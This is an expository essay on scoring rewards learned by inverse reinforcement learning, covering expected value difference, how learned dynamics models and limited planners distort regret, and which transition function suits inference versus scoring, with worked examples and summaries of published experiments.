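# Evaluating Learned Reward Functions by Planning with the True Dynamics

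## What it means to score a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour, such as a pilot's control movements or a taxi driver's routes. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives two main reasons for learning a reward function: writing one by hand takes a lot of trial and error for many tasks, and a reward function carries over to a changed environment better than a copied set of actions does.

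On a benchmark, the designer specifies the true reward (r*) and hides it from the learner, so researchers can evaluate the learned reward (r̂) against it. They seldom compare the two functions directly. Instead, they find the best behaviour under r̂ and measure how much reward it receives under r*.

### Markov decision processes

Most work on IRL describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over start states, a reward function r, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less, and a transition function T. The transition function gives the odds of each outcome:

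T(s′ | s, a) = the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′

In an invented example, a robot can take a short route or a detour to a goal. The short route takes one step, with a 0.95 probability of reaching the goal (reward 10) and a 0.05 probability of slipping into a pit (reward −50). The detour takes two safe steps, with reward 0 for the first and 10 for the second. The episode ends at the goal or in the pit, and γ is 0.9.

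A policy π(a | s) is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

G_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The short way has a return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7. The detour has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the optimal policy takes the detour.

Value iteration is the textbook way to find an optimal policy when the transition function is known. It starts with a value of zero for every state and then sweeps over the states again and again, updating each value from its neighbours:

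Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Vₖ(s′) ]

The first sweep gives the fork a value of 7, from the short way, because the detour's reward is two steps away and has not yet reached the fork. The second sweep raises the value to 9, and the detour becomes the preferred action. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, and the values converge to the point where both sides of the equation agree. Exact planning means repeating these sweeps until the values converge, then taking the best action in every state.

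### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In IRL, the learner has demonstrations and the MDP without its reward, and it searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. This requires an assumption about how the demonstrator gets from a reward to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. It can also be called the "inference planner", since it plays the role of a planner inside the inference algorithm.

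The simplest choice is to assume that the demonstrator is optimal. Real demonstrations contain slips, though, and a single suboptimal action would contradict that assumption outright. So many algorithms assume noisy optimality, usually in the form known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( β Q*(s, a) )

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliable the demonstrator is, from random at zero to nearly optimal when β is very large. At the fork the two actions have values of 9 and 7, so with β = 1 a Boltzmann demonstrator takes the detour about 88% of the time. Under this model, mistakes that lose more return are less likely. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Bayesian IRL as using the same expression to measure how well each candidate reward explains the demonstrations, and returning a probability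 distribution over rewards instead of a single one.

Neither assumption fits people well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes noisy optimality cannot tell whether the student misjudged the time or wanted to finish late. Skalse and Abate argue that behavioural models will always contain such errors outside very narrow domains. A learned reward can therefore be wrong even with unlimited data, which is a good reason to want a trustworthy way to score it.

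### Why comparing the numbers misleads

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) treated this as the key difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which set out the first IRL algorithms. Suppose the robot's demonstrator always takes the detour. An optimal demonstrator would do so for any pit reward below −10, so the demonstrations fit −11 and −1,000 equally well. They also fit a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for a constant reward, as Ju (2019) points out in *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

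Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the ranking of policies alone. Potential shaping is the less obvious case. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add a term to the reward for each transition:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel in pairs along any path, leaving in the long run only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. If the middle of the detour has a potential of 5 and every other state has zero, the detour's two rewards change from 0 and 10 to 4.5 and 5, but its return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that scaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that no other change is safe without further assumptions about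 the MDP.

Noisy demonstrations narrow the set of possible rewards. If β is known, the gap of 2 between the two options can be inferred from how often a Boltzmann demonstrator takes the short way. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, a reward of 7 for the short step, wherever the robot lands, is the same on average as 10 for the goal and −50 for the pit. Unlike the equivalence under shaping, this one holds only under one transition function. If the ground were dry and the robot never slipped, the short way would be better under the original reward (10 against 9), but the detour would still be better under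 the redistributed one (9 against 7).

So subtracting one reward table from another misleads in both directions. A learned reward that puts the pit at −1,000 is off by 950 and costs the robot nothing. One that puts it at −9 is off by only 41, yet it makes the short way look better and sends the robot along the edge. Arora and Doshi reject the direct comparison for this reason. (A distance between rewards can allow for scaling and shaping, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.)

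Comparing policies instead, by counting the states where the learned policy picks the demonstrator's action, avoids that problem but can hide large differences in return. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported both the match rate and the return for a sailing task whose true reward imposed an enormous penalty for sailing into the wind. Two of the methods they tested matched the expert in 93.91% of states, but one had a return of −11.76, equal to the expert's, and the other had −416.44. Most of the losses in the experiment came from a few wrong actions taken against the wind. A match rate also counts a different but equally good action as an error.

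### Expected value difference

The remaining option is to compare consequences by optimising a policy for the learned reward, running it in the environment, and measuring its return under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest IRL work.

The most common number to come out of it is the expected value difference (EVD), which Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) used in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Write π*(r) for a policy that is optimal for reward r under the transition function T. Then

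EVD(r̂) = G_r*( π*(r*) ) − G_r*( π*(r̂) )

Both returns are computed with the true reward, and the learned reward affects only the policy. The difference between them is a regret, the true reward the agent loses by optimising r̂ instead of r*. With exact planning it is never negative, and it is zero for any reward that differs from r* only by scaling and shaping. Suppose an algorithm gets the robot's goal right but gives the pit a reward of zero. Under r̂ the short way is worth 9.5 and the detour 9, so the robot takes the short way, which is worth only 7 under the true reward. The EVD is 9 − 7 = 2.

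A regret of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how much reward was available, and doubling every number in r* would double the regret. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the true reward obtained as a percentage of the maximum possible, which in the robot's case is 7/9, or 78%.

Arora and Doshi recommend a close relative, the inverse learning error (ILE):

ILE = ‖ V^π_E − V^π̂ ‖ₚ

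Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward, and V lists the value of every state under the true reward. The p-norm turns the list of differences into one number. The ILE differs from the EVD in two ways. It counts every state, including those where no episode begins, whereas the EVD weights states by the start distribution. It also uses the demonstrator as its reference, so if the demonstrator is suboptimal, a learned policy that does better than the demonstrator still gets a positive error, because a norm ignores the sign. Both measures need r*, so they can be used in benchmarks but not in the field.

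This way of scoring suits some purposes better than others. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a policy that performs about as well as the expert. They showed that their algorithm finds one, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The return under r* is the right measure for that aim. Skalse and Abate are concerned instead with finding out what the demonstrator wants, and a good return in one environment is only indirect evidence of that.

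### Two planners in one experiment

An IRL experiment usually plans in two places. While the algorithm searches for r̂, the inference planner predicts behaviour from candidate rewards. Once r̂ is found, the scoring planner uses it to compute a policy, and that policy's return is the score. The two planners can differ, and do in the best-known experiments.

Levine and colleagues inferred rewards with a maximum entropy model, a relative of Boltzmann rationality in which the demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of expected reward. They scored the rewards with the optimal deterministic policy instead, because random policies would have unfairly penalised competing methods that do not use the maximum entropy model.

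The robot example shows how such a penalty can arise. If the scoring planner produces a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and is given the true reward, the robot still takes the short way 12% of the time, for a regret of about 0.24. Doubling every number in that reward doesn't change which route is best, but it reduces the regret to about 0.04. The true reward therefore scores worse than a scaled-up copy of itself under a noisy scoring planner, whereas both have zero regret under an optimal one.

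Shah and colleagues separate the two roles more sharply. They infer the reward using a neural network trained to imitate how the demonstrator plans, which introduces approximation error, and then score the reward using optimal planning.

### What the score depends on

The EVD formula takes only r̂ as its argument, but the EVD also depends on several other things. The table starts with the learned reward that misses the pit and changes one thing at a time.

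| What changes | What the robot does at the fork | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes the short way | 2 |
| Learned reward: pit at −1,000 instead of 0 | Takes the detour | 0 |
| Transition function: a 20% chance of slipping instead of 5% | Takes the detour | 0 |
| Planner: Boltzmann policy with β = 1 instead of exact planning | Takes the short way 62% of the time | 1.2 |
| Planner setting: a discount factor of 0.96 while planning | Takes the detour | 0 |
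| Start states: half the episodes begin midway along the detour | Takes the short way | 1 |

Besides the discount factor, the number of sweeps and the tie-breaking rule can affect the score. If value iteration stops after its first sweep and the robot chooses the action with the highest value in that sweep, it takes the short route even when it plans with r*, so the true reward gets the same regret of 2 as the faulty one. If a reward is zero everywhere, both routes are optimal, and the EVD is 0 or 2 depending on how the planner breaks the tie.

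The transition function is used twice, first to compute the policy and then to run it. In the table, it changes in both places at once. A benchmark can also plan with a model fitted to data and then run the policy under the true dynamics, in which case part of the regret may come from the model rather than the reward.

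## How a learned model or a limited planner distorts the score

A learned reward can score badly because the reward is wrong or because the planner optimized it poorly. The planner may have used a learned model (T̂), which estimates the transition function from data, or it may have stopped searching too soon. A single regret figure combines these causes, but simple algebra can separate them.

### Splitting the regret

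Take a learned reward r̂ and two policies for it. One is π*(r̂), which comes from exact planning with the true dynamics T. The other is π̂, the policy that the benchmark's own planner produced. Run both in the real environment and count the true reward r*. The regret of π̂ is then the sum of two parts:

total regret = G_r*( π*(r*) ) − G_r*( π̂ )

reward part = G_r*( π*(r*) ) − G_r*( π*(r̂) )

planning part = G_r*( π*(r̂) ) − G_r*( π̂ )

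The return of π*(r̂) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels in the sum.

The reward part is the EVD, which is never negative and is zero for the true reward. The planning part is the further change in return when the benchmark's planner replaces the exact one.

The planning part of the regret can be positive or negative. A worse planner never collects more of the reward it plans for than an exact planner, but the score measures r*. Where r̂ and r* disagree, a planner that fails to maximise r̂ may find a policy that is better under r*. Planning errors can therefore offset some or all of the harm from a fault in the reward, but no more, since the total regret cannot fall below zero. With the true reward there is no fault to offset, so poor planning can only lower the score.

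In the previous section's robot example, the learned reward that misses the pit had a regret of 2 under exact planning and 1.2 under a Boltzmann policy, so its planning part was −0.8. The policy's noise lowered the regret by sometimes sending the robot down the detour, which was the right route because of the pit.

### Two faulty rewards and three models

A single choice between two actions, Safe and Risky, shows how large the distortion can be. Safe gives a reward of 4. Risky reaches a goal worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a pit worth −10, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Safe is the right choice because its expected reward is higher.

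Suppose two inference algorithms infer every reward correctly except the pit's, perhaps because they assumed the wrong odds when interpreting the demonstrations. Reward A puts the pit at −100 and reward B puts it at −2. With the true odds, Risky is worth −34 under A and 5.2 under B. A planner using A picks Safe and loses nothing, while a planner using B picks Risky and loses 2.

The planner now uses a learned model with incorrect odds, but the policy still runs in the real environment, where the chance of reaching the goal is 0.6.

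| Chance of the goal in the planner's model | Reward | Choice | True return | Reward part | Planning part | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | True reward | Safe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 (correct) | A | Safe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 (correct) | B | Risky | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | True reward | Risky | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | A | Safe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | B | Risky | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
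| 0.4 | True reward | Safe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | A | Safe | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | B | Safe | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

With the optimistic model, Risky appears to be worth 8 under the true reward, so the planner chooses it and gets 2. Under A, Risky appears to be worth −1, so the planner chooses Safe and gets 4. A scores higher than the true reward, even though it makes the pit ten times too deep, because this exaggeration offsets the model's optimism. Anyone who looked only at the returns would also conclude that B is as good as the true reward.

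With the pessimistic model, by contrast, B's fault doesn't show in the score. Risky is worth only 2.8 under B with these odds, less than Safe's 4, so all three rewards lead to Safe and get the full score. B's reward part is still 2, but the model's error cancels it.

With B, the planner chooses Risky when the model's probability is above 0.5. The threshold is 0.7 for the true reward and about 0.95 for A. Any model with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore produces the correct scores, and one above 0.95 gives all three rewards the same return of 2. The size of the model's error is a poor guide to how much it distorts the scores. Models with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.75 are equally far from the true probability, but the model at 0.45 hides the fault in B, while the one at 0.75 makes the true reward score lower than A.

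The planning part of the regret depends on the reward, so running the true reward through the same planner and subtracting its regret from every other score does not correct for the planner. With the 0.9 model, the true reward has a planning part of 2, whereas A and B have none, so the subtraction gives A a regret of −2 and B a regret of 0. Running the true reward is still worthwhile, since any regret it gets must come from the planner. A regret of zero is weaker evidence, because the true reward also gets zero with the 0.4 model, which hides the fault in B.

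### What exact planning with the true dynamics guarantees

If the planner is exact and uses T, π̂ and π*(r̂) are the same policy and the planning part is zero for every reward. In that case, no learned reward can outscore the true one, and if two learned rewards score differently in the same environment, with the same start states and discount factor, the difference comes from the rewards.

The exception is when several policies tie as optimal under a learned reward, because the tie-breaking rule can still change that reward's score. The true reward's score doesn't depend on the rule, since all of its optimal policies earn the same true return.

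The guarantee is also limited, because equal scores do not imply equally good rewards. A and the true reward both score 4 here, but they would lead to different choices if the real chance of reaching the goal were 0.8. This is a reason to test rewards in changed environments as well.

### Measuring the return in the learned model

In the table the planner used the learned model but the policy ran in the real environment. Some evaluations use the model for both steps. That adds a second error, the gap between the return the model predicts for a policy and the return the policy would really get:

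measurement error = Ĝ_r*( π̂ ) − G_r*( π̂ )

Here Ĝ is the return computed in T̂. With the 0.9 model, planning for the true reward and planning for B both lead to Risky, which has a return of 8 in the model. Planning for A leads to Safe, which has a return of 4. A therefore scores 4 below the true reward, and B appears flawless because it matches the true reward. This ranking is wrong, as was the one from running the policies in the real environment, where A scored 2 above the true reward.

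This mistake can be hard to notice. Planning exactly and measuring returns in the same T̂ is a consistent evaluation for a different environment, so the true reward always ranks first, no regret is negative, and the usual sanity check passes. The error shows up only if the benchmark takes the best attainable return from the real environment. The true reward then has a regret of 4 − 8 = −4, which is impossible.

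Planning also tends to increase the measurement error. A planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted return, so it tends to choose actions whose return the model overestimates. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the simulator as its model, but it often did with learned models. For a simulated humanoid, it did so at almost every time step, because it had found actions that the model predicted would let the body float in mid-air. When the task was to catch a ball in a cup, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The same models predicted collisions between ball and cup well enough when they forecast the result of a given series of actions, without a planner searching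 for high returns.

A wrong model can misrank two plans as well as inflate their returns. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which a model trained before a change in the physics predicts a higher score for the plan that does worse in the environment. Updating the model restores the correct ranking.

*One Life to Learn* (2025) tests for this kind of reversal. It compares two prepared plans in each of three scenarios in a game-like world, running both in the learned model and in the real environment. The same plan came out ahead in both settings in all three scenarios. This is encouraging, but ranking two prepared plans is a much easier test of the model than a planner's search for its errors. It is safer to use the model to guide planning and measure the results in the real environment. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) does this for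 robot motion, because reaching the goal in the learned model doesn't guarantee success in the true system.

### What learned models have cost planners

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have compared learned models with the simulator for years, though not to score inferred rewards. They keep the task fixed and swap the model, which shows how much of the planning part of the score comes from the model.

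Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) asked whether a more accurate model leads to better control in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and compared each model's likelihood (how probable it makes the observed transitions) with the reward a planner earned by using it. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to yield more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data that covered the whole range of states.

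They then searched for changes to a good model that would lower the planner's reward without lowering the model's likelihood, adjusting only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. A benchmark would not use a deliberately damaged model, but the experiment shows that a good accuracy figure for T̂ does not prove that scores obtained with it are sound.

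In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2020) tested their planner, BOOTS, which plans a few steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of value for everything after that. It had brought only small gains on a simulated cheetah and a simulated walker, so they planned with the true dynamics to find out whether the learned model was the cause. This improved performance in most cases, by varying amounts, and the learned model did not always achieve a similar gain. Planning 16 steps ahead worked badly for a simulated humanoid. They suspected that the model's errors were compounding, since each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

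Lutter and colleagues made the most systematic of these early comparisons. They trained neural networks on 500 recorded episodes for each of five simulated bodies and devices, and used the same planner with each network. The planner samples action sequences, uses the model to predict their rewards, shifts its sampling towards the best ones, carries out the first action and plans again. They tuned the planner's settings on the simulator and used the same settings for every learned model, which probably favours the simulator a little.

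The learned models came close to the simulator on four of the five systems, but all of them failed on the humanoid. The table gives average rewards for the walker, out of a maximum of 1,000. An ensemble is a group of networks whose predicted rewards the planner averages. A deterministic network predicts one next state, while a stochastic network predicts a distribution over next states.

| Model used by the planner | Stand | Walk | Run |
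|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 967.6 | 920.9 | 590.4 |
| Deterministic ensemble, data from the same task | 897.8 | 869.0 | 464.6 |
| Stochastic ensemble, data from the same task | 690.0 | 750.2 | 158.0 |
| Stochastic ensemble, data from standing only | 690.0 | 426.0 | 140.9 |

With the better type of model, the planner earned 6% or 7% less reward than with the simulator for standing and walking, and 21% less for running. With the other type, it earned 73% less for running.

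The last row matters most for a benchmark that scores rewards. Its three tasks use the same body and physics but reward the walker for different things. With a single model trained on data from standing, the planner earned 71% as much on the standing task as it did with the simulator, 46% as much on walking and 24% as much on running. So a learned model lowers scores more for rewards that lead the agent into situations the data did not cover, which can change the ranking of rewards.

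Prediction accuracy was again a poor indicator of how well the planner would perform. On the ball-in-cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with a model that predicted in coarse time steps, even though that model's prediction error was about ten times larger than that of a model with finer steps.

### Recent measurements

These experiments used fairly small networks that took positions and velocities as input. Much of the newer work uses models that predict from camera images, using a compressed "latent" description of the scene, but model errors still hurt results.

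Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a reward benchmark because its reward is learned. They trained a network to estimate the task score from images, froze it, and then changed the physics of each of four simulated tasks in two ways, for example by rotating the direction of the agent's actions or delaying them. With the outdated dynamics model, the planner had a mean score of 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a model updated over 500 episodes, the mean was 0.678, using the best of the regular evaluations for each change. The reward and the planner stayed the same, so the whole improvement comes from the model. The experimenters chose changes that would break the old model, so an ordinary fitted model should lower the score less. Still, anyone who judged the learned reward by the first score would have badly underestimated it.

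That experiment did not include a comparison with the simulator. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) does. It replaces the learned model in an image-based planner with the real environment, keeping the goal measure and search budget the same. This helped less than one might expect. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a task that involves pushing a block to a target, but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on one that involves going through a doorway into another room. The fall was about 13 episodes in 600 and could be chance, but there was clearly no gain.

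These failures come from the search. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, samples again around them, and repeats this 30 times. In 86 of the 87 failed episodes on the doorway task, and 127 of the 139 on the block task, none of the sampled sequences reached the goal at either of the two points where Gao and colleagues logged the search. Predicting the outcome of every sequence perfectly doesn't help if all the sequences are bad. Gao and colleagues limit the claim to these two tasks and this search budget, and a larger search might well do better.

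They left out a third task, Push-T, because of a problem with the simulator's physics. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a similar problem on the same task. To try out candidate actions, the planner has to copy the current state into a second simulator, but setting the state of Push-T directly doesn't restore the physics solver's internal state. The workaround is to reset the second simulator and replay every action of the episode so far. Without a step like this, the planner's dynamics would differ slightly from the true ones.

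A planner that looks only a short way ahead can also distort the score. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead on sixteen tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its goal was to reach a state taken from an expert's demonstration. With the simulator as its model, it succeeded in 92% of episodes when that state was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. Good actions sometimes move the arm away from its target at first, such as to get the gripper into position, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead scores them poorly even when it predicts their results exactly.

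The learned model succeeded in 76% of episodes with the near target and 40% with the distant one. The simulator therefore had a clear advantage when the planner could look far enough ahead, and almost none when it couldn't. The comparison is imperfect because the simulator's planner measured physical distance to the target, while the learned model's planner measured similarity between image descriptions. Still, it suggests that near-equal scores for a learned model and the simulator don't always mean the model is accurate, since the planner may be too weak for the difference to matter.

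A reward benchmark can therefore still include planning error even when it plans with the true dynamics. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports two separate references for tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state. The first uses hand-written, manually verified models with the ordinary approximate planner. It is not an upper limit, because a model generated by the method under test sometimes earns more reward. No method under test can beat the second reference, which sees the true state and, on most of the tasks, searches the true dynamics exhaustively.

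## Which dynamics to use for inference and which for scoring

An IRL benchmark needs a transition function for inference because the planner has to predict what the demonstrator would do under each candidate reward. This function could be the true dynamics T, the learned model T̂, or the believed dynamics, which describe what the demonstrator expects to happen after each action. The choice matters only if these differ, in which case inference should use the believed dynamics and scoring should use the true ones.

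Inference should use the dynamics the demonstrator believed in, because it explains choices that depended on what the demonstrator expected, rightly or wrongly. Scoring should use the true dynamics, because it measures what an agent would gain or lose by acting on the learned reward, which depends on what really happens. A learned dynamics model is only a substitute for whichever of these is unknown.

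### How a wrong model changes the inferred reward

Return to the choice between Safe, worth 4, and Risky, with its 0.6 chance of a goal worth 10 and its pit penalty of 10. An expert who knows these odds picks Safe. The learner knows every reward except the pit penalty, x, and assumes that the expert is optimal. If it assumes that Risky reaches the goal with probability p, the expert's choice makes sense only when

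4 > 10p − (1 − p)x, which means x > (10p − 4) / (1 − p)

When the learner's model is wrong, the reward it infers compensates for the error. With the correct probability of 0.6, the learner infers a penalty above 5, which is consistent with the true value of 10. With 0.9, Risky looks so attractive that only a penalty above 50 can explain why the expert avoided it. With 0.4, Risky is worth no more than Safe even without a penalty, so any penalty above 0 explains the choice.

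Noisy demonstrations let the learner calculate an exact penalty, but the penalty will be wrong if the learner has the wrong odds. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 who knows the odds picks Safe 88% of the time, and from that frequency the learner can infer that Risky is worth 2. The learner then uses its own value of p to calculate the penalty, x = (10p − 2) / (1 − p). More demonstrations would make the penalty more precise but wouldn't correct an error in p.

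| Chance of the goal assumed in inference | Penalty inferred from the noisy demonstrator | Choice when planning with the same odds | Choice when planning with the true odds | Regret with the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | Safe | Risky | 2 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 10 | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| 0.9 | 70 | Safe | Safe | 0 |

Planning with the same odds leads to Safe in every row because the learner chose the penalty to make Safe the better option under those odds. Any benchmark that reuses the inference model for scoring will therefore tend to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, however wrong the model was. Planning with the true odds reveals the error in the first row but not the one in the last row, because a penalty of 70 also leads to Safe, as reward A's exaggerated penalty did in the previous section.

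*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this result. It calls a behavioural model robust to an error if the inferred reward is still guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. No behavioural model that is insensitive to S′-redistribution is robust to a wrong transition function, and this includes all the standard models. The table shows why, since we can infer the average reward of Risky from the demonstrator's choices, but how it is split between the goal and the pit depends on the assumed odds. Without robustness, the optimal policy can change but doesn't always, and it stays the same in the last row.

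### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

When T is unknown, one can fit T̂ to the transitions in the demonstrations and then infer the reward, but experts seldom take bad actions, so their demonstrations contain little evidence of what those actions lead to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele et al., 2016) proposes estimating the reward and the dynamics together. If an expert keeps avoiding a place, that is some evidence about what would happen there, even if the data contain no visits to it.

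Their algorithm looks for the reward and dynamics that make the demonstrations most likely. Each step of a demonstration contributes two terms:

log π(a | s; reward, believed dynamics) + log P(s′ | s, a; true dynamics)

The first term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the action, and the second measures how well the estimated dynamics explain its outcome. Although the formula distinguishes the believed dynamics from the true ones, the expert was assumed to know the true dynamics in the experiments, so the algorithm had only one transition function to estimate. Without this assumption, observed outcomes would provide no evidence about the beliefs, which would appear only in the first term. A change in the beliefs could then offset a change in the reward, just as a change in the assumed odds can offset a change in the pit penalty.

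Herman and colleagues tested the algorithm on a navigation task on a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, so the agent had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, more reliable paths. The algorithm estimated 45 transition parameters as well as the reward. They compared it with two methods that used dynamics estimated beforehand. Joint estimation gave a higher likelihood to demonstrations from the true model, especially when there was little data, and its dynamics and policies were closer to the true ones. It also did better after they transferred the reward and dynamics to a second satellite image.

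None of these measures isolates the reward. Herman and colleagues did not report returns, and they computed each method's policy with the dynamics that method estimated. The joint method's advantage could therefore come from its better dynamics, a better reward, or both. They built the environment and knew T, so they could have separated these effects by planning with T for every learned reward.

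### Demonstrators with false beliefs

Now suppose the expert wrongly believes that Risky reaches the goal 90% of the time, and so picks it. A learner that uses the true probability of 0.6 infers that the penalty is below 5, which rules out the true value, while a learner that uses the expert's probability infers that it is below 50, which allows the true value. So the true dynamics are the wrong choice for inference here. The expert's beliefs would be wrong for scoring, since planning with a probability of 0.9 gives even the true reward a regret of 2, as in the previous section.

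*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a two-stage method for inferring rewards from such demonstrators. In the first stage, the demonstrator performs tasks whose rewards the researchers know, and the algorithm searches for the dynamics under which the demonstrator's actions would have been close to optimal. In the second, the algorithm keeps these dynamics fixed and uses them to infer the reward of a new task. Fitting the dynamics to the observed transitions would not work, because the transitions show what happened rather than what the demonstrator expected.

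They tested this on a 7-by-7 grid with a simulated user who was confused about the controls. Pressing "left", for example, might move the user down. A standard maximum entropy algorithm failed to learn the reward when it assumed the user knew the true dynamics, but learned accurate rewards when it used the estimated beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the beliefs and the reward at the same time, beat random behaviour but did much worse than the two-stage method.

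Reddy and colleagues optimised a policy for each learned reward and scored the reward by how much true reward the policy collected, which is close to the EVD procedure. They do not name the transition function they used to optimise the policy, but it was presumably the true one, because a planner using the user's scrambled controls would press the wrong buttons even if it had the true reward.

They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The dynamics that best explained the players' actions had a slower game speed than the real game, which fits the impression that players underestimated gravity. The researchers then added software that replaced each key press with the action whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. Their average agreement with the statement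 "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that modelling people's expectations can help them, though slow reactions could also make people play as if the game were slower. It is only indirect evidence about reward learning, because the study did not infer a reward from the players' behaviour.

False beliefs can make demonstrations more useful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with a range of biases, including two that distort the transition function. An illusion of control makes likely outcomes seem more certain than they are, and optimism makes good outcomes seem more likely. In small random environments, a demonstrator with the right amount of optimism revealed more about its reward than a perfectly rational one, provided the learner knew about the bias. For example, in some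 squares of a grid with a hole in the ice, a rational demonstrator moves away from the hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

The benefit depends on modelling the bias. When the learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

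Most of these results involve no scoring dynamics at all. Chan and colleagues measured how much probability the learner gave to the true reward, which requires no planning once inference is over. The exception is a simulated driving task, in which they also optimised a trajectory for the learned reward in the simulator and measured its true return. The bias there was a short planning horizon rather than a false belief, but the results show how far the two kinds of score can diverge:

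| Demonstrator's planning horizon | Cosine similarity of learned and true reward weights | Normalised true return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A return of 1 means the optimal trajectory, and 0 means driving straight ahead at constant speed. The reward with a similarity of only 0.350 earned a fairly high return, while the one with almost perfect similarity earned less than the one with the second-highest similarity. That lower return may be partly due to the planner, since Chan and colleagues could not plan exactly in this environment.

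### Demonstrations from a different environment

An expert can also have accurate beliefs about an environment that differs from the learner's. For example, a self-driving car might learn from demonstrations on a car that handles differently. Inference should then use the dynamics of the expert's car, and scoring should use those of the learner's. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the learner doesn't know the expert's dynamics and uses its own for inference.

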